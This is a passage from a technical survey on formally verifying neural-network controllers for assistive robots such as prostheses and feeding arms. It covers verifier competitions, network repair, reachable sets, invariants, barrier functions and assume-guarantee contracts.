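The order of the splits matters, so Davis and colleagues try several before choosing one. In one version, they count the other ReLUs that become stable in each of the two resulting cases and score the split as ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the two counts. A split that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while five in each scores 2.3. Uneven splits are bad because they leave one case nearly as hard as the original problem. Looking ahead in this way let verifiers solve up to 57% more problems.

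Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so no ordering can remove the underlying difficulty. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve a large family of notoriously hard problems. One is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a, or not b, or c".

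*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test networks that encode such puzzles, here with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition above fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such unit per condition, the network can add up the failures. Each input must also be 0 or 1, so the network separately adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that brings both totals to zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that can always find such an input, or prove that none exists, can solve 3-SAT.

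No known algorithm solves every puzzle of this kind in time that grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. Tools usually remain sound and return "unknown" when time runs out.

That applies only to the worst case, and a particular prosthesis network may be easy to verify. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its output. One set of problems in the competition came from a program called Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify by adding unstable ReLUs without changing its outputs. Developers can also train networks in ways that make later proofs easier, and the competition included some of these networks.

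### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares neural network verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Kaulen and colleagues. What can be proved about a network depends as much on the set of inputs as on the network's size.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Set of inputs to cover |
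|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within fixed bounds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distances, angles and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
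| Photograph classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | From one changed pixel to all of them |

This table lists networks that people entered, and the tools did not necessarily settle every question about them. The problems that cover a whole operating range involve small networks with few inputs, while the problems for networks with millions of parameters mostly concern slight changes to one image. A camera on a feeding arm moves tens of centimetres during a meal, tens of thousands of times the example movement in the MetaRoom row.

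In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, ahead of NeuralSAT. Verification has become much faster. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Marabou, another well-known verifier, did not compete that year. Davis and colleagues tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits, the largest with six layers of 256 units, or roughly half a million weights. Older methods that hand the whole problem to a general-purpose exact solver scale poorly with network size, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

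Robot models are far larger. π0.5 has about 20 times as many weights as VGGNet-16 and about 40,000 times as many as the small transformers, which are a fairer comparison because π0.5 is also built from transformers. Those small transformers were simplified versions with two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of their images correctly.

Verification is closer to feasible for prosthesis controllers. The most similar networks in the competition estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from recent sensor readings. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. But the robustness problems for these networks vary only 2 to 16 inputs at a time, while Shim and colleagues' prosthesis network receives 5,236 numbers, all of which change as the wearer walks.

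### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. A counterexample is easy to check, but a result of "verified" usually comes with no evidence that an outsider could check quickly. The competition therefore included networks with known but hard-to-find counterexamples, to catch verifiers that wrongly reported "verified". It also deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one.

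SobolBox samples inputs and reports high confidence when it finds no violation. The organisers counted 55 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 5 for NeuralSAT, 2 for CORA and none for α,β-CROWN. The comparison illustrates the difference between thorough sampling and proof, although NeuralSAT and CORA attempt proofs and still had errors.

Rounding is also a problem, because a proof may treat the weights as exact real numbers, while computers round the result of each operation. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a specification on one computer and satisfied it on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, SobolBox's count rose from 55 to 437, and three tools had between 17 and 20 errors each. An error of a millionth would not matter to a prosthetic ankle, so an engineer can avoid most such disputes by proving a slightly stricter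 limit than the device needs. The competition eventually aims to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Repairing a network for a prosthetic ankle

When a verifier or a test finds a violation, someone has to change the network. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) tried this on a powered lower-leg prosthesis. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. It used recent thigh and shin angles and angular velocities to compute a target ankle angle. They trained it on one able-bodied person's ordinary walking.

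The team wanted the network to obey three kinds of rule. The target angle had to stay within a fixed range, which was −14 to 24 degrees in the walking trial. It could change only by a limited amount from one command to the next. The network also had to avoid certain combinations of thigh and ankle angle, since a clinician might identify some as harmful to a particular patient's joints.

The repair changes the weights of one layer and leaves the rest alone. It solves

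minimise Σₙ (yₙ − tₙ)² + δ, subject to rule Ψ at every sample it must cover

where yₙ is the network's output for sample n, tₙ is the recorded ankle angle, and δ bounds the change in any weight. The first term keeps the walking pattern close to the original, and the second discourages large edits. Each ReLU also needs a variable φ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The squares and these whole-number variables make the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program, a type that commercial software can solve. The software searches through combinations of on and off states, much as a verifier does.

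Majd and colleagues used 150 samples for each repair and another 2,000 for testing. The violation results below are averages over 50 runs.

| Rule | Fixed by repair | Fixed by retraining | Fixed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of ankle angle | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Change between commands | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Forbidden combinations of angles | 93% | 76% | 72% |

Repair took between two and eight minutes on average and caused new violations in at most 0.2% of previously safe test samples. Its clear advantage over retraining was on the third rule. The same able-bodied person then walked on the prosthesis for 10 minutes, using an adapter that holds a prosthetic ankle beside the natural one. The commands obeyed the range and rate limits, even when the heavier, off-centre device produced strides unlike those in the training data.

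The paper's theorem guarantees less than a reader might expect. It states that the repaired network obeys the rule at every sample included in the repair. Its proof takes one sentence, because the software accepts only weights that satisfy the rule at those samples. Compare

Ψ holds at x₁, x₂, …, x₁₅₀

with the verification problem, in which Ψ must hold at every x in a continuous set. Majd and colleagues acknowledge that nothing is guaranteed for other inputs, and the rates below 100% in the table show that violations do remain. For the range limit, a hand-written clip like the one in Molinaro and colleagues' exoskeleton controller would guarantee more with less work, since it would hold the command between −14 and 24 degrees for every input. Repair has a better case when the rule depends on several inputs and abrupt corrections would disturb the wearer's stride.

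### From samples to small regions

A companion paper by the same researchers, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023), alternates repair with checks by a sound verifier. After each repair, the verifier looks for remaining counterexamples, which become samples for the next repair. If it finds none, the rule holds throughout the set it searched, but the loop is not guaranteed to end.

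They tried the loop on the range limit, using a box around each sample in which every input could shift by up to ε. With ε = 0.5, the network was safe throughout every box after one repair. With ε = 1, it was safe throughout 88% of the boxes after two repairs and all of them after three. This improves on the theorem because each box contains infinitely many untested inputs.

The boxes still cover very little of the input space. If each of the network's 40 inputs could vary over a range ten times as wide as the box, one box would fill only 1/10⁴⁰ of the space. Actual walking uses a tiny part of that space, so this fraction understates how much of walking the boxes cover, but an unusual stumble could easily fall outside every box.

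Repair also becomes slow as networks grow. With 256 units in each hidden layer, the software ran for 10 hours before the researchers stopped it and took the best solution it had found. Changing only a few units may help. In a network with 64 units per layer, repairing ten well-chosen units for 30 minutes came close to the result of a full six-hour repair.

Verification alone is easier because the weights stay fixed. The original prosthesis network has about 3,500 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, so a current verifier could probably prove or disprove the range limit for a much larger set of inputs. It might return a counterexample in which the thigh rotates at full speed while its angle stays the same for ten readings in a row. No leg can move like that, so the engineer would have to exclude such inputs and run the verifier again.

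### A provable limit and the right torque

Impossible inputs are hard to exclude because, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the inputs a network will receive in use rarely have a precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, as in the prosthesis study. An input set that is too wide produces absurd counterexamples, but narrowing it too much may leave out the stumble from which the wearer most needs protection.

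By contrast, the easiest output conditions to write are often too weak. Suppose a verifier proves that an ankle torque never exceeds 1.5 Nm/kg in either direction, and the right torque at one moment of push-off is +1.2. Like the exoskeleton's clip, this limit still allows a command with the wrong sign, such as −1.2. It also allows zero, which would leave the wearer without help. A network that always outputs zero would even pass the common robustness test, which requires similar inputs to give similar outputs.

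A stronger specification would keep the command close to the right torque:

|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed x

To use it, engineers need a formula for t(x), the right torque for any combination of readings. They train a network because they don't have that formula. They could use the older controller's torque as t(x), but the proof would then treat any fault in that controller as correct, and the controller's settings differ between users.

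Units and time steps can also be wrong. Majd and colleagues give one limit on the ankle as 2 degrees per second, but their formula compares each command with the previous one, so they presumably mean 2 degrees per time step. At 2 degrees per second, the ankle would need 19 seconds to cross its permitted range. A verifier would accept either limit, and only someone who knows how people walk would notice that the per-second limit makes walking impossible.

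Partial specifications can capture more of what people want. ACAS Xu's engineers wrote one that forbids the network from reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. For a prosthesis, a similar rule might forbid a strong push-off torque while the load cell registers no weight on the foot. Another could require torque to increase with the forward bending moment during a stated part of the stride. Verifiers can already check rules of this form on some networks, but a clinician would have to confirm that each rule suits the wearer.

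Even a clear rule is hard to express when a network's input is a camera image. The feeding arm's limit is in centimetres, but its network receives pixels, and no simple formula describes every image of a mouth 5 cm away. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. One set of problems in VNN-COMP works around it with an image-generating network, which produces a road scene from a chosen distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether another network recovers the distance from the generated image. The verifier therefore has to consider five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only scenes that the image-generating network can produce. An equivalent proof for the feeding arm would cover users with beards or oxygen tubes only if the image-generating network could produce images of them.

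Readable variables would make some of these rules easier to state, but the competition's standard specification language cannot refer to a network's hidden units. To prove something about an estimated joint moment or mouth distance, engineers must therefore make it an output of the network they submit. The exoskeleton's moment estimator already outputs its estimate, so a verifier could check limits on that estimate directly. If a larger policy computes the number internally, engineers would first have to cut the network at that layer or add the number to its outputs.

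## How does a proof about a network become a proof about a moving robot?

Suppose a verifier proves that the feeding arm's network never commands an approach speed above 10 cm per second. The fork starts 25 cm from the mouth, and the network issues a command every 0.1 seconds. At the maximum speed, the fork advances 1 cm per command. It reaches the 5 cm limit after 20 commands and the mouth after 25, even though every command stays within the proved bound.

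The harm comes from the sequence of commands, so a proof about the movement must include how each command changes the next distance the network receives. The two main ways to do this are to calculate every state the robot could reach within a fixed time, and to find a condition that every step preserves, which then holds for as long as the robot runs.

### Following every possible state

A reachable set contains every state the robot could be in at a given moment. If R₀ is the set of possible starting states, then

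Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Rₜ }

where π is the network and f is the model of the robot's motion. The robot is safe up to step T if none of the sets from R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state. Calculating these sets exactly usually takes too long, so software encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box also contains some states that the robot can't reach, and the next step carries these forward along with the real ones.

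The feeding arm shows how quickly this can spoil a proof. Suppose the network always sets the speed to v = 2(d − 5) cm per second, where d is the distance to the mouth in centimetres. After 0.1 seconds, the new distance is d′ = d − 0.1v = 0.8d + 1, so if d starts between 15 and 25 cm, it ends between 13 and 21 cm. But a program that treats speed and distance as separate ranges finds speeds from 20 to 40 cm per second and allows any speed at any distance. It therefore combines the shortest distance with the highest speed (15 − 4 = 11) and the longest distance with the lowest speed (25 − 2 = 23), which gives a wider range of 11 to 23 cm.

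| Step | True range of d (cm) | Calculated range (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 to 25.0 | 15.0 to 25.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 to 21.0 | 11.0 to 23.0 |
| 2 | 11.4 to 17.8 | 7.4 to 21.8 |
| 3 | 10.1 to 15.2 | 4.0 to 21.3 |

After three steps, the program can no longer prove the 5 cm rule, although the fork is still more than 10 cm away. The true range shrinks by a fifth at each step, while the calculated range grows by a fifth. The calculation pairs high speeds with short distances, which this network never does. Practical tools keep some of the connection between speed and distance, so their errors grow more slowly.

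Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this growth for a simulated rover steered by a small network. They calculated the region of starting states from which the rover could hit an obstacle within a given time. A widely used set-based tool produced a region 1.86 times as large as theirs for 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their own region is also an overestimate, so the tool's true error is probably larger.

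Lin and colleagues' method computes the worst outcome from every point on a grid instead of using simple shapes. For another controller of the same rover, it found many unsafe starting states that 10,000 random simulations from each grid point missed. But grids become impractical as variables are added. At 100 points per variable, the rover's position and heading need a million grid points, while the seven angles and seven speeds of a seven-joint arm would need 10²⁸.

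If the robot uses a camera, the software must also work out which images each state could produce. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this by describing how each object's image changes with the state, such as how the image of a pole rotates with its angle. On three standard simulated tasks, the method produced useful reachable sets several steps ahead for images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, but the bounds loosened with each step. It needs a known model of the motion and a scene that separates into distinct objects, so it suits a simulated pole better than a face that turns and opens its mouth.

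Reachable-set tools rarely cover more than a few hundred steps, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026). Three hundred steps cover half a minute of a meal at ten commands a second, or three seconds of walking at the 100 cycles a second of Shim and colleagues' prosthesis.

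The networks in standard tests are small too. *Closing the Loop* (2026) evaluates its method on nine such tests, and one of the controllers has two hidden layers of 25 units. The paper also replaces continuous motion with discrete steps, so its proofs do not directly cover what happens between steps.

### A condition that every step preserves

An invariant avoids this growth because each step of the proof starts from the same set of states. For the feeding arm, the invariant is d ≥ d_min, where d_min is 5 cm.

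The network proof is a bound on a single output. A verifier shows that for every distance from d_min to the arm's full reach, and for every permitted value of the other inputs,

v ≤ c(d − d_min)

With c = 2 per second, the network may command at most 40 cm per second when the fork is 25 cm away, 2 cm per second at 6 cm, and zero at 5 cm. If the network receives d as an input, a verifier can check this condition directly, because both sides are linear.

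The rest is ordinary algebra. The distance changes by d′ = d − v·Δt, where Δt is the time between commands. Replacing v with its upper limit and subtracting d_min from both sides gives

d′ − d_min ≥ (1 − c·Δt)(d − d_min)

If c·Δt is at most 1, the right-hand side cannot be negative while d ≥ d_min. With Δt = 0.1 seconds, c·Δt is 0.2, so each step leaves at least 80% of the margin. A fork that starts 25 cm away is at least 21 cm away after one step and at least 17.8 cm away after two. Every step that begins at 5 cm or more also ends at 5 cm or more, so the fork never passes the limit. It also cannot pass the limit between commands, because in this model it moves at a constant speed until the next command.

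The condition on c·Δt is necessary. If the computer slows to one command every 0.6 seconds, c·Δt rises to 1.2. From 10 cm, the network may command 10 cm per second, so the fork travels 6 cm before the next command and ends up 4 cm from the mouth. The proof about the network is still correct, but the algebra no longer extends it to the robot's motion.

This proves safety but not liveness. To show that the food arrives, the verifier could also check a lower bound, such as v ≥ d − 5. Each step would then remove at least a tenth of the remaining margin, and a fork that started 25 cm away would be within 3 mm of its stopping point after four seconds.

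### From a control envelope to a network specification

The rule v ≤ c(d − d_min) is a simple control envelope: it gives all the safe actions in each state without choosing one. Engineers have proved envelopes for more complicated machines in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A typical statement is

start → [(controller; motion)*] safe

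The star means "any number of times", so the statement means that the system is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion, from every permitted start. The motion can follow a differential equation, even one that nobody can solve with a formula. A program called KeYmaera X helps people build these proofs and checks them.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to reuse such proofs for neural networks. Software first converts the proven envelope into a formula that relates each state to the actions permitted there. A verifier then checks that

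invariant(s) ⇒ permitted(s, π(s)) for every state s

If this holds, the envelope allows every action the network takes, so the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network. Engineers can therefore analyse the network and the robot's motion separately.

Which actions are permitted often depends on a nonlinear formula, such as the one for the distance an arm travels while braking. That distance is v²/(2B), where v is the arm's speed and B its deceleration. If B is 50 cm/s², the arm travels 4 cm from a speed of 20 cm/s but 16 cm from 40 cm/s. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues enclosed each formula's curve between straight lines, used an existing verifier, and checked any doubtful cases exactly.

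They tested the method on eight aircraft networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network handles a different previous instruction. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two networks were safe and six were not. In one counterexample, a network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Both instructions would have satisfied a limit on the rate of climb or descent. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a simulated airship. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

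### Writing the condition once

In Teuber and colleagues' work, one program proves the envelope, another checks the network, and people have to confirm by hand that the two results fit together. They can easily make a mistake, for example because developers often rescale a network's inputs, so an input of 0.3 might represent a distance of 11 cm.

Engineers can avoid this kind of mismatch with Vehicle, a language in which they write the condition once and in ordinary units. Software translates it into questions for the verifier Marabou and into a definition for a theorem prover, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Developers can also use the condition as a penalty during training. Daggitt and colleagues write the whole argument as

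ψ(N) and, for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here, N is the network, ψ the condition on it, S the ordinary software, W the model of the physical world, and Φ the safety of the whole system. For the feeding arm, ψ is the speed rule, W is d′ = d − v·Δt, and Φ is the 5 cm rule. The right-hand part covers every function that satisfies ψ. If engineers retrain the network, they therefore need to repeat only the check of ψ(N).

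Daggitt and colleagues connected Vehicle to four theorem provers and proved in each one that a simulated car in a crosswind never leaves the road, provided sensor errors and changes in the wind stay within stated limits. The theorem provers accept Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the proof.

### Proving that a patient never receives too much of a drug

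The same team used Vehicle for a simulated medical device that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the case from a clinical angle. Like designers of assistive robots, designers of dosing devices have to predict how a human body will respond.

Their model treats the body as one well-mixed volume V. A swallowed dose D enters the blood at a rate set by kₐ and leaves at a rate set by kₑ. After time t, it contributes a concentration of

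C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

This rises to a peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from every dose so far.

The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. It chooses each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Marabou verified that

c + (peak added by the new dose) ≤ C_safe

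for every current concentration c from zero to the limit C_safe. If the limit is 40 units and the blood contains 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak. The 15 units correspond to the fork's remaining margin, d − d_min. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq then shows that the total never exceeds C_safe, however many doses the device gives. The proof works because earlier doses are already past their peaks when the next one arrives.

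The result depends on several assumptions about the patient and the treatment:

- The patient is 18 to 89 years old, weighs 50 to 100 kg, and has a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white blood cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre.
- The time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak.
- The values of kₐ, kₑ and V are correct for this patient and stay the same throughout treatment.

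The assumption of constant values is the most worrying, because vancomycin can damage the kidneys that remove it, which would slow its elimination. Measuring the concentration before each dose would reveal the drug left over from earlier doses, but the new dose would also peak higher than the model predicts.

The theorem also has a gap. The network's first dose depends on any drug already in the patient's blood, but the formal total includes only doses from the device. As written, the theorem therefore limits the full concentration only for patients who start with no drug in their blood. The verified network property would probably support a corrected version, since it holds for every starting concentration up to the limit.

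The theorem also allows doses that are too small to cure the infection. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them, because they wanted to demonstrate the method of proof.

### Learning the boundary of the safe states

Engineers can guess the feeding arm's invariant, but a more complicated machine may have no obvious one. Researchers can instead train a separate network, B(x), to mark out a set of safe states in which B(x) ≥ 0. B is a control barrier function if this set contains no unsafe state and if, everywhere in the set, some available action satisfies

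dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. B may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. For the feeding arm, B = d − 5 and dB/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 5). This is the earlier speed rule with α in place of c.

Training encourages B to meet the condition, but someone still has to prove that it does so everywhere. Vertovec and colleagues proved this by branch and bound, dividing the state space into small regions and bounding both the value and the slope of B. They verified barrier functions for six simulated systems, including a drone near an obstacle and a cart that carries a pole and must stay within a stretch of track. The easiest proof took less than two seconds, while the hardest took 36 minutes and about three million regions. An older exact method finished only two of the four systems they compared it on, and took more than 300 times as long.

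None of the six is an assistive robot, and each has only two to four state variables. The condition requires only that a safe action exists, not that the robot's policy chooses it. Engineers therefore need either another proof about the policy or a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions.

### Friction, soft tissue, cloth and people

Each of these proofs is about equations that leave out some details of the physical system. For example, Vertovec and colleagues' model of the cart includes friction where the pole turns but neglects friction between the cart and its track. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists finding correct and useful simplifications of the environment as an open problem for robots that learn by trial and error.

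The feeding-arm proof assumes that the fork moves at exactly the commanded speed. If it always moved 10% too fast, c·Δt would effectively rise from 0.2 to 0.22, and the proof would still hold. A steady drift is more dangerous. Suppose the arm sags 1 mm towards the user in every step, even when it should hold still. When the fork is 5 cm from the mouth, the network commands zero speed, as the verifier proved it would. If it keeps commanding zero, the fork touches the mouth five seconds later.

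Engineers can allow for drift if they know its size. Here, they could require v ≤ 2(d − 5.5), which makes the fork aim for 5.5 cm and back away if it gets closer. With the drift included,

d′ ≥ d − 0.2(d − 5.5) − 0.1 = 0.8d + 1

which is at least 5 whenever d is at least 5. An extra 5 mm restores the guarantee, but only if nobody has underestimated the drift. Friction is hard to bound in this way because it changes with wear and temperature. A joint can also stick until the motor pushes hard enough, then jump.

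Soft tissue causes a different error. An exoskeleton pushes on the leg through straps, skin and muscle, which deform before the bone moves. A model that treats this connection as rigid will predict the wrong size and timing for the force on the joint, even if the motor torque is exactly right.

Cloth has too many possible shapes for the methods above. A model that represents a sleeve as a grid of 20 × 20 points, each with three coordinates and three velocities, needs 2,400 state variables. Engineers could still use a much simpler model to prove a limit on how hard a dressing robot pulls, but that would not show that the user's arm ends up in the sleeve.

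Human reactions are harder still, because the proof depends on a stated set of movements the person might make. As with a network's inputs, a set limited to normal walking would leave out stumbles. But if the set includes every movement a body can make, no controller can guarantee that the wearer of a prosthesis never falls, since people can throw themselves off balance whatever the leg does. People also change their behaviour as they get used to a device. A wearer who has come to trust the leg may put more weight on it on a steep staircase than anyone did during data collection for the model.

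## How are guarantees about separate parts joined?

The proof for the feeding arm assumed that the distance to the mouth was known. In a real arm, a camera and a neural network estimate that distance, a controller chooses the speed, motors move the fork, and a person eats from it. Each of these needs a different kind of evidence, and different companies may supply the parts. Engineers combine the evidence using assume-guarantee contracts.

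### What a contract contains

A contract pairs an assumption A about what a part receives with a guarantee G about what the part then does. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, write this as A ⇒ G, so a part meets its contract if G is true whenever A is. The feeding arm might have these three contracts, where d is the true distance and d̂ is the estimate:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
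|---|---|---|
| Camera and its network | The room is well lit and the user faces the camera | d̂ is within 1 cm of d |
| Controller | d̂ lies in the range that the verifier covered | The speed command is at most 2(d̂ − 5) cm/s, and never beyond 50 cm/s in either direction |
| Motors | The command is within 50 cm/s in either direction | The fork moves at the commanded speed |

To join two parts, engineers must show that what one guarantees implies what the next assumes:

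G₁ ⇒ A₂

The contracts for the controller and the motors can be joined because both use the same limit of 50 cm/s. If the controller could command 60 cm/s, both contracts might still be true, but nobody could conclude from them how the fork moves.

A contract also counts as met when its assumption is false. In a dark room, the camera's network meets its contract whatever number it outputs, because the contract covers only well-lit rooms. Someone therefore has to show that the room is well lit, or write another contract for dark rooms.

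Contracts make it easier to replace a part, because the rest of the proof remains valid if the new part assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. A camera with an error of at most 0.5 cm qualifies if it works in the same light, but not if it needs brighter light. Vin and colleagues consider this especially useful for learned parts, which developers retrain often, because only the retrained part needs new evidence.

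### Circular assumptions

Suppose that, under one contract, the camera's estimate is accurate as long as the arm moves slowly, because fast movement blurs the picture. Under another, the arm moves slowly as long as the estimate is accurate. Together, these contracts don't guarantee that the arm is always slow and the estimate always accurate. An arm that moves fast with a wrong estimate also satisfies both, since both assumptions are then false.

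The order of events can remove the circularity. The picture at step t depends on how fast the arm moved just before it, and the arm's next speed depends on that picture. If the arm starts at rest, the first picture is sharp, so the first movement is slow. The second picture is then sharp too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The basic feeding-arm proof uses the same kind of argument for its invariant.

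The argument works for safety properties but can fail for liveness. If the arm approaches only after the user opens their mouth, and the user opens it only after the arm approaches, both contracts hold but the food never arrives.

### Readable variables as connections

A contract between two parts has to refer to something that passes between them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels or latent features. "Within 1 cm of the true distance" is a usable guarantee because a true distance exists. To write a similar guarantee for one of the feeding arm's 256 latent numbers, someone would first have to find out what that number should equal. Retraining could also change what the number represents, and a proof about the controller would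 then no longer apply.

Zheng and colleagues want the description of a connection to include, besides a name and a unit, the coordinate system, the time to which the value refers, its uncertainty, and what the part outputs when it cannot determine the value. For the feeding arm, the value might be the distance in centimetres from the tip of the fork to the user's lips when the camera took the picture, with an error of up to 1 cm, or "unknown" if the mouth is not visible in the picture. The controller then needs a rule for "unknown", such as stopping.

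A value in the right format can still mean the wrong thing. If a carer leans in behind the user, the network might measure the distance to the carer's mouth. The controller would receive a plausible number in centimetres and follow its speed rule while the fork moved too close to the user. Zheng and colleagues warn that such an error can pass every format check and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows.

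### Adding sensor error and a moving head

The basic proof used the rule v ≤ c(d − d_min), with c = 2 per second and d_min = 5 cm. The controller has only the estimate, so its rule is really v ≤ c(d̂ − d_min). If the estimate can be too high by e, the most that the rule allows is

v ≤ c(d + e − d_min)

This is the old rule with d_min − e in place of d_min, so the rest of the algebra is unchanged. With e = 1 cm, the fork stays at least 4 cm from the mouth. But the verifier has to cover more inputs than before. At a true distance of 4 cm, the estimate may be as low as 3 cm, so a check that began at 5 cm would leave a gap between the two contracts.

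The basic proof also assumed that the head keeps still. If the head can move towards the fork at up to w, each time step Δt removes a further w·Δt from the distance:

d′ ≥ d − c·Δt(d + e − d_min) − w·Δt

The smallest distance that every step preserves is now

d_low = d_min − e − w/c

With w = 10 cm/s, w/c is 5 cm and d_low is 5 − 1 − 5 = −1 cm. Because this distance is negative, the proof no longer excludes contact. If the camera always reads 1 cm too high and the arm moves as far forward as its rule allows, a fork 5 cm away touches a steadily advancing mouth after about 0.8 seconds. The fork spends most of that time backing away, because the rule requires a negative speed whenever the estimate is below 5 cm. If the arm only stopped instead of backing away, the distance would have no lower limit.

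Engineers could restore the 5 cm gap by setting d_min to 11 cm, but the user would then have to lean 11 cm for each bite, which some users cannot do. They could instead raise c to 5 per second, which would cut the loss from head movement to 2 cm. But the arm would then have to change speed more sharply, and this simple model assumes it can do so instantly and that the camera image is never out of date.

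### The weakest assumption

Engineers can measure the camera's error with a ruler and test the motors on a bench, but the figure for w is much less reliable. If a cough or a muscle spasm moves the head at 50 cm/s, w/c becomes 25 cm, and the arm would have to aim for a distance of 31 cm to keep a 5 cm gap. Even if a team measured the user's fastest head movement over a hundred meals, a later movement could be faster.

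*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* identifies assumptions about people as an open problem for assume-guarantee reasoning, since the person supplies part of the robot's input. People vary over the day as they tire, and their abilities can improve or decline over months, so a value of w measured in the first week may be too low by the tenth. Designers can't retrain or replace the user to meet a contract, so they have to design the robot to allow for this uncertainty.

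### Why camera perception resists contracts

The camera's contract requires the estimate to be within 1 cm of d for every image of a face at distance d. A verifier cannot check this directly because no formula over pixels defines "a face at distance d", a problem called the embedding gap.

One response is to start from the robot's safety requirement and calculate how accurate the estimate must be for the rest of the proof to succeed. Researchers call this required accuracy a perception contract. If a gap of 3 cm were acceptable and the head kept still, the feeding arm could tolerate a 2 cm error in the estimate. Testers can then compare the camera's errors with that limit.

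In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object that such a contract gives no measure of safety when the camera's error exceeds the contract's limit. An error of 2.1 cm would void the proof whether it occurred in one image out of a million or in every second image.

### Measured error rates in place of a formula

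Watson and colleagues replaced the camera and its network with a table of measured errors. For each true state s, testers count how often the network reports each estimate y:

α(s)(y) = number of times the network reported y in state s / number of tests in state s

The model draws an estimate from this table at each step, lets the ordinary controller respond, and calculates the next state. A program can then compute the exact probability of failure in this model. The network's size doesn't affect this computation, because the table has the same number of entries for small and large networks.

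The researchers applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of the taxiway. They divided the possible positions and headings into 15 states and made separate tables for bright and dark images. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. For dark images taken when the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network reported the correct state 499 times but reported a turned aircraft 621 times.

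Watson and colleagues then calculated the risk that the aircraft would leave the safe area, meaning that it would stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees from it. Each run had two periods of 20 steps, and the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
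| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Both kinds of image pooled in one table | 30.7% |

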